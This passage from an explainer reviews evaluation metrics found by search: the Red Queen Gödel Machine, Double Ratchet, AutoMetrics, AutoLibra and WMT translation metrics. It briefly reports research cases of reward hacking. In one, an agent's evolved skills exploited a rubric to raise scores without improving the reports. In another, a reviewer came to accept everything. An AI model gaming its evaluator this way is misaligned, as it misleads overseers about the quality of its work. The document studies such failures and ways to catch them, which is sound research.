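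A team could also freeze a metric found by search, give it a version number and use it to rescore old outputs. If the metric calls a language model, the team would also need to keep that exact model available. The need for comparability is therefore a reason to freeze any metric, whether it was designed by people or found by search. It counts most against systems that revise the metric while they are still improving, because their early and late scores can't be compared unless someone rescores the saved outputs with a single version.

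## The case for letting the metric change while a checked set stays fixed

A fixed evaluator eventually stops separating good changes from bad ones. But if a system can rewrite its evaluator freely, a rising score may only mean that the evaluator has become easier to score well on. A compromise meant to avoid both problems is to let a search change the evaluator but make each new version compete on an anchor set. This is a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, such as research papers that human reviewers have accepted or rejected.

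Two systems from 2026 let the metric change while a checked set stays fixed. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces whole AI reviewers and graders and checks them on about 100 labelled examples. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Double Ratchet, which builds a metric out of small fault detectors and fits it to only ten labelled examples.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

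A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Practical versions test each rewrite instead of proving that it is better, and the test usually stays fixed. Iacob and colleagues let the test change too. They named their version partly after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

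No benchmark can score a newly written scientific paper, but one exists for reviewing, because researchers have collected papers along with the real decisions to accept or reject them. In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues therefore had their system improve a writer and a reviewer together, with 100 of these papers, half of them accepted, as the anchor set.

The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace contains the prompts and code for a writer and a reviewer, along with a meta-agent, a model that edits the workspace. The search starts from one workspace and repeatedly chooses between two steps.

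1. It picks a workspace and has the meta-agent make an edited copy, which joins the archive.
2. It picks a workspace and tests one of its agents once. A reviewer passes if its verdict on an anchor paper matches the real decision. A writer passes if the reviewer currently in charge accepts its paper.

When the search picks a workspace to edit, it combines each workspace's test results with those of all its descendants. A workspace that passed 4 of 10 tests, but whose edited copies passed 30 of 40, would count as 34 out of 50. The search can therefore keep building on an edit that brings no immediate gain. This rule comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system with a fixed evaluator. A version of that system is the main baseline.

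Only one reviewer is active at a time, and it stays frozen for an epoch, the period between two checkpoints. That reviewer applies the same standard to every writer within an epoch, so the search can compare their scores.

Meanwhile, the reviewers in other workspaces of the Red Queen system compete on the anchor papers to take over, and giving the writers higher scores doesn't help them win. *DecoEvo*, a related system that evolves rubrics, also avoids selecting for higher scores, because a rubric that is easier to satisfy could create apparent progress. The meta-agent that edits the Red Queen reviewers learns only from a separate set of training papers and has no access to the results on the anchor papers. Iacob and colleagues keep a third set unused until the search is over, so that they can test the reviewers on papers that weren't used to choose them.

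### One replacement, step by step

At a checkpoint, the system compares the reviewer in charge with every challenger that has judged at least five anchor papers. Choosing by raw accuracy would favour a challenger that had judged only a few papers and been lucky. The system therefore uses a cautious estimate,

score = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + correct verdicts, 1 + wrong verdicts).

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each value of a reviewer's true accuracy is, given its record so far. By this calculation, the true accuracy has a 95% chance of being above the score. Suppose the records at a checkpoint are as follows (the numbers are invented).

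| Reviewer | Correct verdicts | Raw accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | 30 of 40 | 75% | 0.62 |
| Challenger A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| Challenger B | 34 of 40 | 85% | 0.73 |

Challenger A has a perfect record but too little evidence, so B takes over. If two reviewers tie, the one in charge stays. The rule is not very strict, though. A sixth correct verdict would have raised A's score to 0.65, enough to beat the reviewer in charge if B had not been there. A reviewer that is right 75% of the time has about an 18% chance of getting six papers in a row right.

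The system then freezes B for the next epoch and deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. Each result is stored with a list of the evaluators that affected it, so the system can find those scores and keep the rest, including all results on the anchor papers. It also keeps the papers the writers produced.

Deleting the old scores matters because they can keep a writer ahead who does worse by the new standard. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 18 of 20 papers by writer P and 12 of 20 by writer Q, and the new reviewer accepts 7 of the same papers by P and 11 by Q. Q is better by the new standard, but if the system added the old and new scores together, P would still lead 25 to 23.

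Reading old papers again is expensive. The system limits the cost by re-scoring a writer's papers only when the search returns to that writer. It also spaces the checkpoints exponentially, after 1, 2, 4 and 8 evaluations and so on. If the search runs for B evaluations and each checkpoint comes ρ times as late as the previous one, the number of repeat scorings is at most

ρB / (ρ − 1),

which is 2B when the intervals double. The cost therefore grows in proportion to the length of the search. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, re-scoring everything at every checkpoint would take at most 16,383 repeat scorings. If the system re-scored everything after every evaluation, it would need more than 75 million.

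If the system tested every candidate reviewer on the whole anchor set, each replacement would be certain to raise accuracy on that set. In practice, it relies on estimates of accuracy. If each estimate is within η of the true value, a new reviewer can be less accurate than the old one by up to 2η, so errors of 5 percentage points could hide a drop of 10.

### Results on papers, code and proofs

An evaluator that never changes can stop distinguishing better writers from worse ones. This happened when Iacob and colleagues ran the paper search with a smaller model and did not replace the reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although only half of the human-written papers in the dataset had been accepted.

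In the main experiment, each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged them.

| AI reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer at similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's fixed prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Reviewer from an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Baseline's reviewer | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
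| Mean | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The mean acceptance rate was 1.78 times the baseline's with a similar amount of search. For the best writer it was 1.86 times, but finding that writer took about five times as much search. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but without that reviewer the ratios fall only slightly, to 1.64 and 1.70. All four reviewers accepted more of the new writers' papers, so the writers did not just overfit to one of them.

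But no person judged any of these papers, and the four AI reviewers' acceptance rates for the same 100 papers by the best writer ranged from 5% to 86%. The acceptance rates therefore don't show how good the papers are, and the increase could reflect preferences that AI reviewers share.

Iacob and colleagues also tested the system on coding, where programs can already check the result. They used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software engineering tasks. The search used both the benchmark's tests and verdicts from an evolving code reviewer. The reviewer's anchor set was 114 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, half of which had passed the tests.

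At low reasoning effort, the resulting Red Queen coder passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the baseline. GPT-6 Astra, the model both coders use, passed 68.8% with standard software around it. The Red Queen coder also led the baseline by two tasks at medium effort and by one at high effort. All three comparisons used the same 28 tasks, so the results are not independent, and a lead this small could easily be chance.

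The reviewer's verdicts probably don't explain the lead. Iacob and colleagues compared the verdicts with the test results and found that every reviewer before the last one accepted nearly all patches, including those that failed. The system replaced its reviewer 11 times, using a rule that promotes the best one available even if it is poor. The winning coder appeared after only the third replacement, when the reviewers still gave the search almost no useful signal.

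Another possible explanation is that edits meant for the reviewer also helped the coder. In this run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected both. On Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter coding tasks, 90% did. The Red Queen coder passed 71.7% of Polyglot's 166 held-out tasks and the baseline passed 69.9%, a difference of three tasks, but its search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the baseline's.

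The results on mathematical proofs are mixed. The system evolved a prover and a grader together, using 100 human-graded proofs of Olympiad problems as its anchor set. When its search cost was closest to the baseline's, the Red Queen prover averaged 3.73 out of 7, the same as the baseline. A longer search found a prover that averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for IMO25, a hand-built pipeline for Olympiad problems. But IMO25 earned full marks on 55.0% of gradings, compared with 48.3% for the new prover.

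The panel of graders also included the one that had evolved with the new prover. Without that grader's scores, the prover averaged 4.03 and IMO25 averaged 4.08. With 20 problems, this difference is too small to show which is better, so the search appears to have roughly matched a specialist pipeline without using its hand-written Olympiad methods.

Iacob and colleagues then ran smaller proof searches with parts of the system removed. The full system's grader gave exactly the same mark as people on 67.3% of 548 proofs. This fell to 56.0% when the system could not replace its grader. But another control reached 65.7% by letting both roles evolve under a fixed evaluator, and the margins of error were about 10 points either way. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much replacing the grader contributed.

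Deleting old scores lets a new evaluator redirect the search, but it isn't yet clear that the search ends with better agents. When the system kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of workspaces, and the correlation between the old and new rankings stayed at 0.90 or above. Deleting them changed the ranking permanently. But in the paper search with the smaller model, the best reviewer reached 95.0% accuracy on the anchor papers with deletion and 92.9% without it, again with margins of error of about 10 points.

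The same framework can also change the tasks and leave the evaluator alone. In one experiment, agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk. Partway through the search, obstacles appeared in the robot's path and later became wider. The final test was jumping as high as possible, a task the search had never used. Searches with obstacles scored 19% higher on average than searches without them, and all five produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without obstacles. People designed the obstacles and decided when to introduce them, so this is evidence for changing the test, but not for having a machine decide how to change it.

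These searches were short. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to learn how far the method can scale. Cost is one obstacle, because evaluation uses most of the computation. In the paper-reviewing task, Iacob and colleagues cut the cost by a factor of about 13 by using a cheaper open model for the reviewers and keeping GPT-5.5 only for the edits, with little loss of accuracy in the best reviewer.

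### A metric made of fault detectors

Finding 100 trusted labels is easy when a public dataset exists, but many organisations that want to improve an AI agent have no such dataset. Double Ratchet is meant for them. It improves an agent that writes, revises and retires its own skills, which are stored instructions it can reuse on later tasks. The agent needs a metric to tell which skills help, so Double Ratchet evolves one alongside the skills.

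The metric combines small detectors, each of which checks for one kind of fault. If the agent writes database queries, for example, one detector might check whether a query runs and another whether it ignores a date range in the user's question. A search proposes detectors, revises them, combines them and removes any that stop being useful. A person can inspect the finished metric because its parts are small and separate.

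The search fits the metric to an anchor set of ten labelled examples, and a held-out audit then checks it on other labelled examples that the search never uses. Many different metrics could fit the ten examples equally well, so the search also uses a large supply of unlabelled outputs and favours metrics that yield consensus about those outputs.

Zhang and colleagues could not test Double Ratchet by comparing its metric with the existing one, since the method is for tasks that have none. They asked instead how much of the improvement from a trusted metric it could recover. They ran the same skill search twice, once with the evolved metric and once with a trusted one, and calculated

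share retained = improvement with the evolved metric / improvement with the trusted metric.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents retained between 88% and 110% of the improvement they make when learning from correct answers. They measured this on held-out cases across three tasks: short Python programs, database queries for businesses, and written reports. Suppose an agent starts at 50% and reaches 60% when it learns from correct answers. Retaining 88% of that improvement would take it to 58.8%, and retaining 110% would take it to 61%.

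This is an impressive result for ten labels. Two runs of a search can end at different scores by chance, so a share above 100% does not necessarily mean that the evolved metric was better than the correct answers. The result for reports is weaker evidence than the others because reports have no correct answers. The trusted metric there was the best available rubric, which is itself a proxy.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones it needed. The metric still worked without the process for revising and retiring detectors, but when they removed the safeguards that tied it to the anchor examples, it collapsed into a detector that carried no information about quality. Consensus probably cannot prevent this by itself, because detectors that never find a fault agree perfectly. Labelled examples expose the problem as long as some of them are bad, because such a detector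 would miss every bad one.

The choice of examples and agreement measure also matters. When the judge in Wahi's test lost its rubric, the scoring code filled in the same default score every time, yet the average error against the human scores went down. The Red Queen anchor sets for papers and code are harder to satisfy with a constant answer because half of their examples are acceptances and half are rejections. A reviewer that always gives the same verdict is right only 50% of the time.

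A rough outside test suggests that the Red Queen system also depends on its labels. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the system to run without them, using only what an agent could observe during a task. On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks, it passed 33.7%, hardly more than the 31.8% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. On a set of banking tasks, both passed 41.2%. When the fixed-evaluator search could use the benchmark's own scores, it passed 42.6% of the office tasks and 56.4% of the banking tasks. The test allowed only six attempts at each task and started afresh every time, so evaluators had much less time to improve than in the original experiments.

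*SkillLift* (2026) instead uses trusted scores to guide changes to a rubric. The rubric scores most of an agent's skills, and a more reliable but more resource-intensive check scores a few of them. If the two rankings diverge too far, a language model rewrites the rubric. The model is given the skills that the check scores differently but the rubric scores the same. It may only add or strengthen criteria that a judge could apply by reading the skill itself. This rule is meant to keep the model from copying the check's scores into the rubric, which would make the rankings match without making the rubric better at judging new skills.

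Double Ratchet's own safeguards did not catch every problem. In the report task, the agent's skills evolved to exploit the rubric, raising the score without improving the reports. An independent judge outside the search caught this, and one detector was enough to fix it. A judge given each report's purpose then compared the new reports with those from before the skills evolved, and it preferred the new ones in 77% of the pairs with a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system like this needs outside checks as well as an anchor set, and that its designers should expect failures.

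### What an anchor set cannot measure

An anchor set removes the limit imposed by a fixed metric, but it also limits how many times the evaluator can be replaced. Iacob and colleagues show that if the system compares evaluators on the whole set and counts every example equally, each new evaluator has to get at least one more example right than the last. With 100 examples, there can be at most 100 replacements. Once an evaluator gets all 100 right, no challenger can replace it, even one that is much better at judging things the examples don't cover.

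In a plain-language account of the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues admit that a fixed anchor "pins the evaluation to whatever that ground truth can already measure". They also acknowledge in the paper that the evaluators can drift if the labels are noisy or biased. The labels in their own experiments come from conference reviewers and Olympiad graders, who make mistakes.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that agreement with a fixed set of outputs depends only on the judge and those outputs. Repeating the check as the agents change can show that the judge is stable, but not that it is right about their new outputs, which may contain kinds of error that none of the old ones had.

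In the paper-writing experiment, the baseline's reviewer was the most accurate on held-out human-written papers, matching 88% of the real decisions. It accepted 45% of those papers, but between 64% and 86% of the papers by the three AI writers. This gap looks like the preference for AI-written text that other researchers have found in language models, and a check on human-written papers could not reveal it.

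The solution that Iacob and colleagues propose is to keep the anchor set as a safeguard and add other goals on top of it. Whenever the system replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. It then rewarded the next generation of reviewers for rejecting them. The new objective was

Q = a/2 + b/4 + c/4,

where a is the share of good human-written papers that a reviewer accepts, b is the share of bad ones that it rejects, and c is the share of the collected AI-written papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so neither shortcut works.

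The reviewer selected under this objective accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the Red Queen writers. Its instructions require a clear contribution and claims backed by evidence, and they warn, "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone." The search had produced these instructions early on, before the new objective applied, so the objective only selected them. The reviewer's accuracy was 80%, down from 84% for the one it replaced.

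This shows that a system can correct a fault that its anchor set doesn't measure, once people have noticed the fault and written an objective for it. It is harder to say whether the correction is right, because similar acceptance rates are a sensible goal only if the AI-written papers are about as good as the human-written ones. The objective also counts the old reviewer's every acceptance of an AI-written paper as a mistake. Some of those papers may have deserved acceptance, but Iacob and colleagues showed none of them to human reviewers.

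They used the same method for code on DeepSWE, where the tests do show which acceptances were mistakes. Nearly nine in ten of the patches that the earlier reviewers accepted had passed the tests. Unless the system filtered out those patches, it was rewarding new reviewers for rejecting mostly correct code. The final reviewer was much better at catching bad patches. On 337 patches that both it and an earlier reviewer judged, it accepted 19% of those that failed the tests, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47% of the patches that passed, down from 89%.

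## Do metrics found by search agree with people better than hand-made ones?

An anchor set is only useful if a search can turn its labels into a metric that agrees with people about new outputs. Researchers have measured this agreement for product descriptions, chatbots, travel plans, AI agents and translations. Metrics found by search usually agree with people better than hand-made ones do, but often by a small margin, and much of the gain comes from the components available to the search. In machine translation, where learned metrics have the longest record, untrained formulas recently outperformed them again on one kind of test.

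### How AutoMetrics builds a metric

AutoMetrics, built by Ryan and colleagues, starts with a task description and a few dozen outputs that people have rated, then works in four steps.

1. It generates judges. A language model compares outputs that people rated highly with outputs they rated poorly, and lists ways in which they differ. By default, this produces 17 LLM judges: ten that score a single criterion, five with a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5, one that sees rated examples, and one whose instructions an optimiser rewrites.
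2. It retrieves candidates from these 17 judges and a library of 48 existing metrics, which includes BLEU, ROUGE, readability formulas and reward models. Every metric has a card describing its purpose and limits. A search engine and then a language model use the cards to pick the 30 metrics that best suit the task.
3. It runs all 30 on the rated outputs, gives each one a weight, and keeps five.
4. It writes a report that lists the chosen metrics, their weights and how well they correlate with the ratings.

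The third step uses partial least squares, a form of regression that copes with many overlapping measurements and few labels. Let X be a table with one row for each rated output and one column for each metric, where every column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let y be the human ratings. The method finds the weights

w* = argmax cov(Xw, y)², subject to ‖w‖ = 1,

where Xw is the weighted sum of the metrics' scores. In words, it looks for the weighted sum that rises and falls most strongly with the ratings. The condition ‖w‖ = 1 fixes the overall size of the weights, since otherwise doubling them all would raise the covariance.

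Partial least squares weights each metric in proportion to its own correlation with the ratings. If three metrics correlate with the ratings at 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Ordinary regression instead estimates what each metric adds to the others, and its weights become unstable with 30 metrics and only a few dozen ratings. Partial least squares avoids this instability, but it can count the same quality twice, because two nearly identical metrics both get their full weight.

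The system keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, positive or negative, and fits the weights again. It then drops any generated judge with a negative weight, because a higher score from a judge is meant to indicate a better output. Finally, it puts the weighted sum on the same scale as the ratings, which doesn't affect the ranking.

In one run on the product descriptions, all five surviving metrics were generated judges. One graded descriptions by comparing them with rated examples. The others scored formatting, the call to action, the use of customer reviews and how well the description avoided product weaknesses. Formatting received 26% of the weight and avoiding weaknesses 15%. Because the weights are visible, the seller could object that a formatting error matters less than a repeated complaint.

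### Reading the correlations

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on human ratings of five kinds of text. People scored simplified sentences from 1 to 100, scored chatbot answers and travel plans from 1 to 5, and graded product descriptions as good or bad. Programmers accepted or rejected code suggestions.

Two of the baselines represent hand-made evaluation. One is whichever existing metric did best on a separate set of ratings. The other is an LLM judge that follows the human raters' original instructions, where available. The table gives Kendall's τ, averaged over five runs, with two language models, both weak by current standards.

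| Task | Best existing metric | LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
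| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics had the highest correlation on all five tasks. Its lead over the next-best method was large on product descriptions, at 0.110, but only between 0.007 and 0.022 on the other four. On travel plans, the next-best method reached 0.353. That method, which is missing from the table, has a model pick three criteria and their weights without any labels.

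With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics led on three tasks and roughly tied on chatbot helpfulness. On travel plans, its correlation was −0.034, slightly worse than random ordering, while the plain judge reached 0.199 without using any ratings. The search had only 37 travel plans to learn from. The margin of error was ±0.17, so the true correlation could be weakly positive, but a team with that little data could easily end up with a useless metric.

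The other AutoMetrics values range from 0.145 to 0.382, which is modest agreement. Simplified sentences were rated on a 100-point scale, which produces few ties, so τ converts fairly well into the share of pairs that a metric orders as people did. With Qwen3-32B, that share was about 66% for AutoMetrics and about 65% for the plain judge. Product descriptions were graded only good or bad, which limits how high τ can go, so the result of 0.382 is better than it looks. If the researchers used tau-b, it means the metric ranked the good description higher in roughly three-quarters of pairs with one good and one bad description.

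In the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Ryan and colleagues report an improvement over an LLM judge of up to 33.4%, with the largest gain on product descriptions. But their table shows improvements on that task of 40% with Qwen3-32B and 107% with GPT-4o-mini. The closest improvement on any task is 32%, for travel plans with Qwen3-32B. The 33.4% figure may be a mistake, since 0.334 is the correlation that AutoMetrics reached on product descriptions with GPT-4o-mini.

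Percentage gains are a poor way to compare small correlations. For code suggestions with Qwen3-32B, the correlation rose almost sixfold, from 0.025 to 0.145, but the resulting metric is still a weak predictor of which suggestions programmers will accept.

The search rarely chose traditional formulas. Of the 125 metrics it selected across 25 runs with Qwen3-32B, 103 were newly generated, and 20 of the other 22 were reward models. But on four of the five tasks it had few formulas to choose from, because those tasks lacked the human-written references that 29 of the 48 existing metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, require.

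Scoring programs written by a language model also did badly. Ryan and colleagues tested such programs, written in Python, on about 30 kinds of rating and found an average τ of 0.159, compared with 0.281 for generated judges with a single criterion. The programs were better than those judges at predicting ratings of wordiness, which code can measure. So on these tasks, AutoMetrics mostly replaced one general set of instructions for a judge with several specific ones, and used human ratings to weight them.

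Depending on the task, the finished metrics gave lower scores to between 81.0% and 97.8% of outputs that had been deliberately worsened with a language model. A colleague who rated 150 sentence pairs detected 83% of the damaged ones, so the metrics were roughly as good as one person at detecting this kind of damage.

### Eighty labels, plus the labels inside the components

When Ryan and colleagues varied the number of ratings from 5 to as many as 640, performance on three tasks levelled off at about 80 ratings. With fewer ratings, results differed widely between runs, partly because some candidates fit a small sample by chance. Performance can also level off at a low level. The code dataset contains 5,204 suggestions, but the metric's correlation with programmers' decisions was only about 0.15. The researchers note that a better search method might make use of more data.

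Including existing metrics can lower a search's score when ratings are scarce. In development tests on travel plans, a search restricted to generated judges scored 0.433, but adding the library of existing metrics lowered this to 0.329. The system therefore leaves out the library by default when there are fewer than 80 ratings.

The count of 80 excludes the labels used to build the components. One run for chatbot helpfulness used two reward models, one of which was trained on a collection of about 80,000 preference comparisons. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) report in *MetaMetrics* that an earlier release of that collection drew on HelpSteer2, the dataset used for this task. The reward model may therefore have been trained on some of the answers that Ryan and colleagues tested it on. No such reward model would be available for a task unlike any in existing datasets.

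Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one language model perform worse when another model applies them. A team that upgrades its judge model therefore has to repeat the search, although it can reuse the same ratings. The scores from before and after the upgrade then come from different metrics.

### Training an airline agent with a searched metric

Agreement with ratings matters partly because a metric might replace a training signal that is harder to obtain. Ryan and colleagues tried this with a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The benchmark has 50 tasks and checks automatically whether the agent completed each one, so its score is a verifiable reward. They used 25 tasks for training and kept 25 for the final test.

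The agent ran eight times on each training task, and AutoMetrics used the benchmark's results in place of human ratings. It produced five metrics and dropped two that had negative weights. The remaining three scored whether the agent applied membership benefits correctly, handed cases over to human staff when it should, and followed company policy. Together they correlated with the benchmark's results at only τ = 0.247.

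An automatic optimiser then rewrote the agent's instructions, once using the verifiable reward and once using the searched metric. The original agent completed 60% of the test tasks, averaged over five trials. The agent optimised with the verifiable reward completed 68%, and the one optimised with the searched metric 72%. The 4-point gap between the optimised agents equals one of the 25 tasks, and the margins of error were 11 and 6 percentage points, so the two performed about equally well.

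This shows that a metric with a fairly weak correlation can still guide improvement on a small benchmark. This may be because the judges explain their scores. An explanation that the agent ignored a baggage rule gives the optimiser more information than a fail mark does.

The search learned from the verifiable reward on the same training tasks, so the test does not show that a searched metric can stand in for such a reward where none exists. Human ratings would contain more mistakes and might reflect a less definite goal. The researchers also warn that the metrics may have picked up peculiarities of those 25 tasks. The experiment was too small to show whether such a metric remains accurate under stronger optimisation.

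### What other searches choose from

MetaMetrics, by Winata and colleagues, searches for the best way to combine a fixed list of existing metrics, without inventing new criteria. One version searches for a weight for each metric by trying a set of weights, measuring how well the combined score agrees with people, and using the results so far to choose the next set. The other version uses boosted decision trees, which can capture more complicated relationships, such as a metric that matters only when another is low.

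This approach needs many ratings for each task. For summaries, answers to questions and image captions, Winata and colleagues fitted the combination on 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. In one caption dataset, that 30% was about 1,760 of 5,882 rated image-caption pairs. For translation, they used three years of professional ratings. When Ryan and colleagues fitted the MetaMetrics components to their own much smaller datasets, the correlation was −0.214 on product descriptions and −0.119 on travel plans.

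On summaries, combining metrics improved agreement with human ratings, but adding a good LLM judge improved it far more. When MetaMetrics could combine only older metrics such as BLEU, its average τ with human ratings was 0.210, compared with 0.130 for BLEU alone. G-Eval, a hand-written prompt for GPT-4, reached 0.422 by itself. MetaMetrics reached 0.447 when G-Eval and another model-based metric were available to it.

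Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025) designed *AutoLibra* for AI agents. It learns from comments, while the other two systems learn from ratings. A person looks at everything an agent did on a task and writes one comment, which takes less than five minutes. A language model breaks the comment into separate remarks and links each to what the agent did. For example, when a person complained that a shopping agent failed to choose an iPhone 14 or 15, the model linked the complaint to the moment the agent selected an iPhone 16 Pro. Another model groups similar remarks and turns each group into a criterion with good and bad examples.

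An LLM judge then applies the criteria to each run and returns a positive verdict, a negative one or "not applicable". To compare sets of criteria, Zhu and colleagues use

coverage = remarks that match a verdict / all remarks

redundancy = verdicts that match no remark / all verdicts,

where a match requires the same behaviour and the same positive or negative opinion. Suppose people made ten remarks and the judge gave 20 verdicts, eight of which each matched a different remark. Coverage would be 80% and redundancy 60%. The search generates 20 sets of between 4 and 13 criteria. It looks at those within one percentage point of the best coverage and picks the least redundant, then repeats the process with a narrower range of sizes.

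| System | What it searches over | What people provide |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMetrics | Generated judges, existing metrics and their weights | About 80 ratings |
| MetaMetrics | Ways of combining existing metrics | Often more than a thousand ratings per task |
| AutoLibra | Sets of written criteria for agent behaviour | One comment on each of about 80 agent runs |

With comments on about 80 runs per dataset, AutoLibra's best criteria covered 88% of remarks about web agents but only 60% of remarks about agents in social role-play. Coverage was less than 5% worse on comments the search had not used. These figures can't be compared with Kendall's τ because they measure whether the criteria pick up what people mention, not whether they rank agents in the same order as people would. In addition, a language model decides what counts as a match, so a vague criterion could be counted as covering many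 different remarks.

People checked a sample of the results and fully agreed with 95% of the links between remarks and behaviour, 92% of the judge's verdicts and 90% of the matches. They could see the model's answers, which may have made them more likely to agree. They didn't check how the model grouped the remarks, because there were more than 400 to sort.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the criteria with lists that experts had drawn up by hand. For web agents, AutoLibra divided the experts' broad category of getting stuck during navigation into more specific problems, such as repeating actions and failing to recover from errors. It also added a criterion for inefficient searches. But it missed errors in interpreting what was on the screen, which caused a quarter of the failures in the experts' analysis. The people who commented on the runs had seen them only as text, so they couldn't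 have noticed such errors.

The criteria helped improve agents. Two of the researchers rewrote an agent's instructions for a puzzle game, aiming only to raise its scores on the criteria, and over three rounds its success rate rose from 33.3% to 52.7%. Some of this gain may have come from the researchers' own understanding of the game. In another test, the researchers used the criteria to choose training examples for a web agent, and its success rate rose from 34.8% to 39.7%. Choosing examples with a judge that checked only whether the agent had reached its goal produced no significant gain.

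### How trained metrics displaced BLEU in translation

Learned metrics have been tested for much longer in machine translation. The field's standard metric was for many years BLEU, a 2002 formula that measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference, so it scores a good translation poorly if it is worded differently.

Human ratings from the annual WMT competition became training data for learned metrics. COMET-22, a widely used example, converts the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and predicts a human score from them. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that COMET-22 was trained on ratings collected for WMT between 2017 and 2019 and on another set of rated translations.

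Those were direct assessments, in which a rater gives the whole translation a score from 0 to 100. *Remedy* (2025) describes these ratings as crowdsourced and sometimes less precise than those of professional translators. In a more careful method called MQM, professionals mark every error and its severity. A minor error usually lowers the score by one point and a major error by five. In a newer method called ESA, raters mark errors without classifying them by type, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100.

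The trained metrics required far more human work than AutoMetrics. *Remedy* reports that the 2024 competition alone supplied 68,502 segments (sentences or short passages) with MQM ratings and 232,289 with ESA ratings. The trained metrics therefore replaced a formula that people had designed, but training them took many thousands of human judgements.

By 2022, the evidence against BLEU was strong enough that WMT used the title of its findings on metrics, which Winata and colleagues cite, to tell researchers to stop using it. The table shows how large the difference had become in the 2023 competition. The first column averages results over three language pairs, and the others cover English-to-German translation. The middle two columns give Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The last column gives the share of pairs of translations that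 the metric orders as people do, with ties taken into account.

| Metric | Overall average | Ranking of systems | Scores of single segments | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.696 | 0.917 | 0.192 | 52.0% |
| COMET | 0.779 | 0.990 | 0.432 | 57.5% |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.825 | 0.980 | 0.695 | 60.4% |
| MetaMetrics, decision trees | 0.825 | 0.992 | 0.680 | 61.6% |
| Weighted average of metrics | 0.827 | 0.989 | 0.690 | 61.3% |

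BLEU was already fairly good at ranking whole systems from English to German. Trained metrics improved on it most when scoring single segments, where XCOMET-Ensemble, a later trained metric, raised the correlation with human judgments from 0.192 to 0.695. The improvement looks smaller in the last column, where agreement with people rose from 52.0% to 60.4%. Even the best metrics disagreed with people on more than a third of pairs.

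MetaMetrics only equals XCOMET-Ensemble's overall average on this test, although Winata and colleagues present it as the new leader, and a plain weighted average of the metrics scored slightly higher than both. Searching for a more elaborate combination added almost nothing once the available metrics were good. The search helped more with question answering, where MetaMetrics reached a τ of 0.536, compared with 0.484 for a weighted average and 0.494 for the best single formula.

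### The reversal in 2025

The 2025 competition covered 16 language pairs and was harder than earlier ones. Its texts were longer, an automatic tool had picked passages that were difficult to translate, and the target languages included Maasai and Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues compared the scores from 48 automatic evaluators with the human ratings.

Evaluators based on large language models were the best at ranking whole translation systems. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore did best on single segments, ahead of the trained metrics that had recently done well. None of these three was trained on human ratings. chrF, a formula from 2015, counts the short sequences of characters that a translation shares with its reference. YiSi-1 and BERTScore use a language model to compare the meanings of words, but people designed the formula that turns those comparisons into a score.

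Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. One plausible explanation is that the trained metrics had learned from ratings of shorter texts, more familiar languages and weaker translation systems. The choice of texts may also have contributed. To save human effort, the organisers showed raters only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This may have favoured texts on which chrF can tell translations apart.

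Whatever the cause, the result weakens the view that learned metrics steadily replace hand-made ones. A formula that isn't trained on ratings can't become outdated the way a metric trained on old ratings can. But it still depends on people, because all three leading metrics need reference translations, which professional translators wrote from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Lin's experiment with exam answers also suggests that references matter, since the official answer mattered more to the judges than detailed marking criteria.

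Other tests in the competition exposed weaknesses that an average correlation can hide. Some evaluators gave good scores to fluent text with the wrong meaning, and some showed a consistent gender bias. Evaluators agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data.

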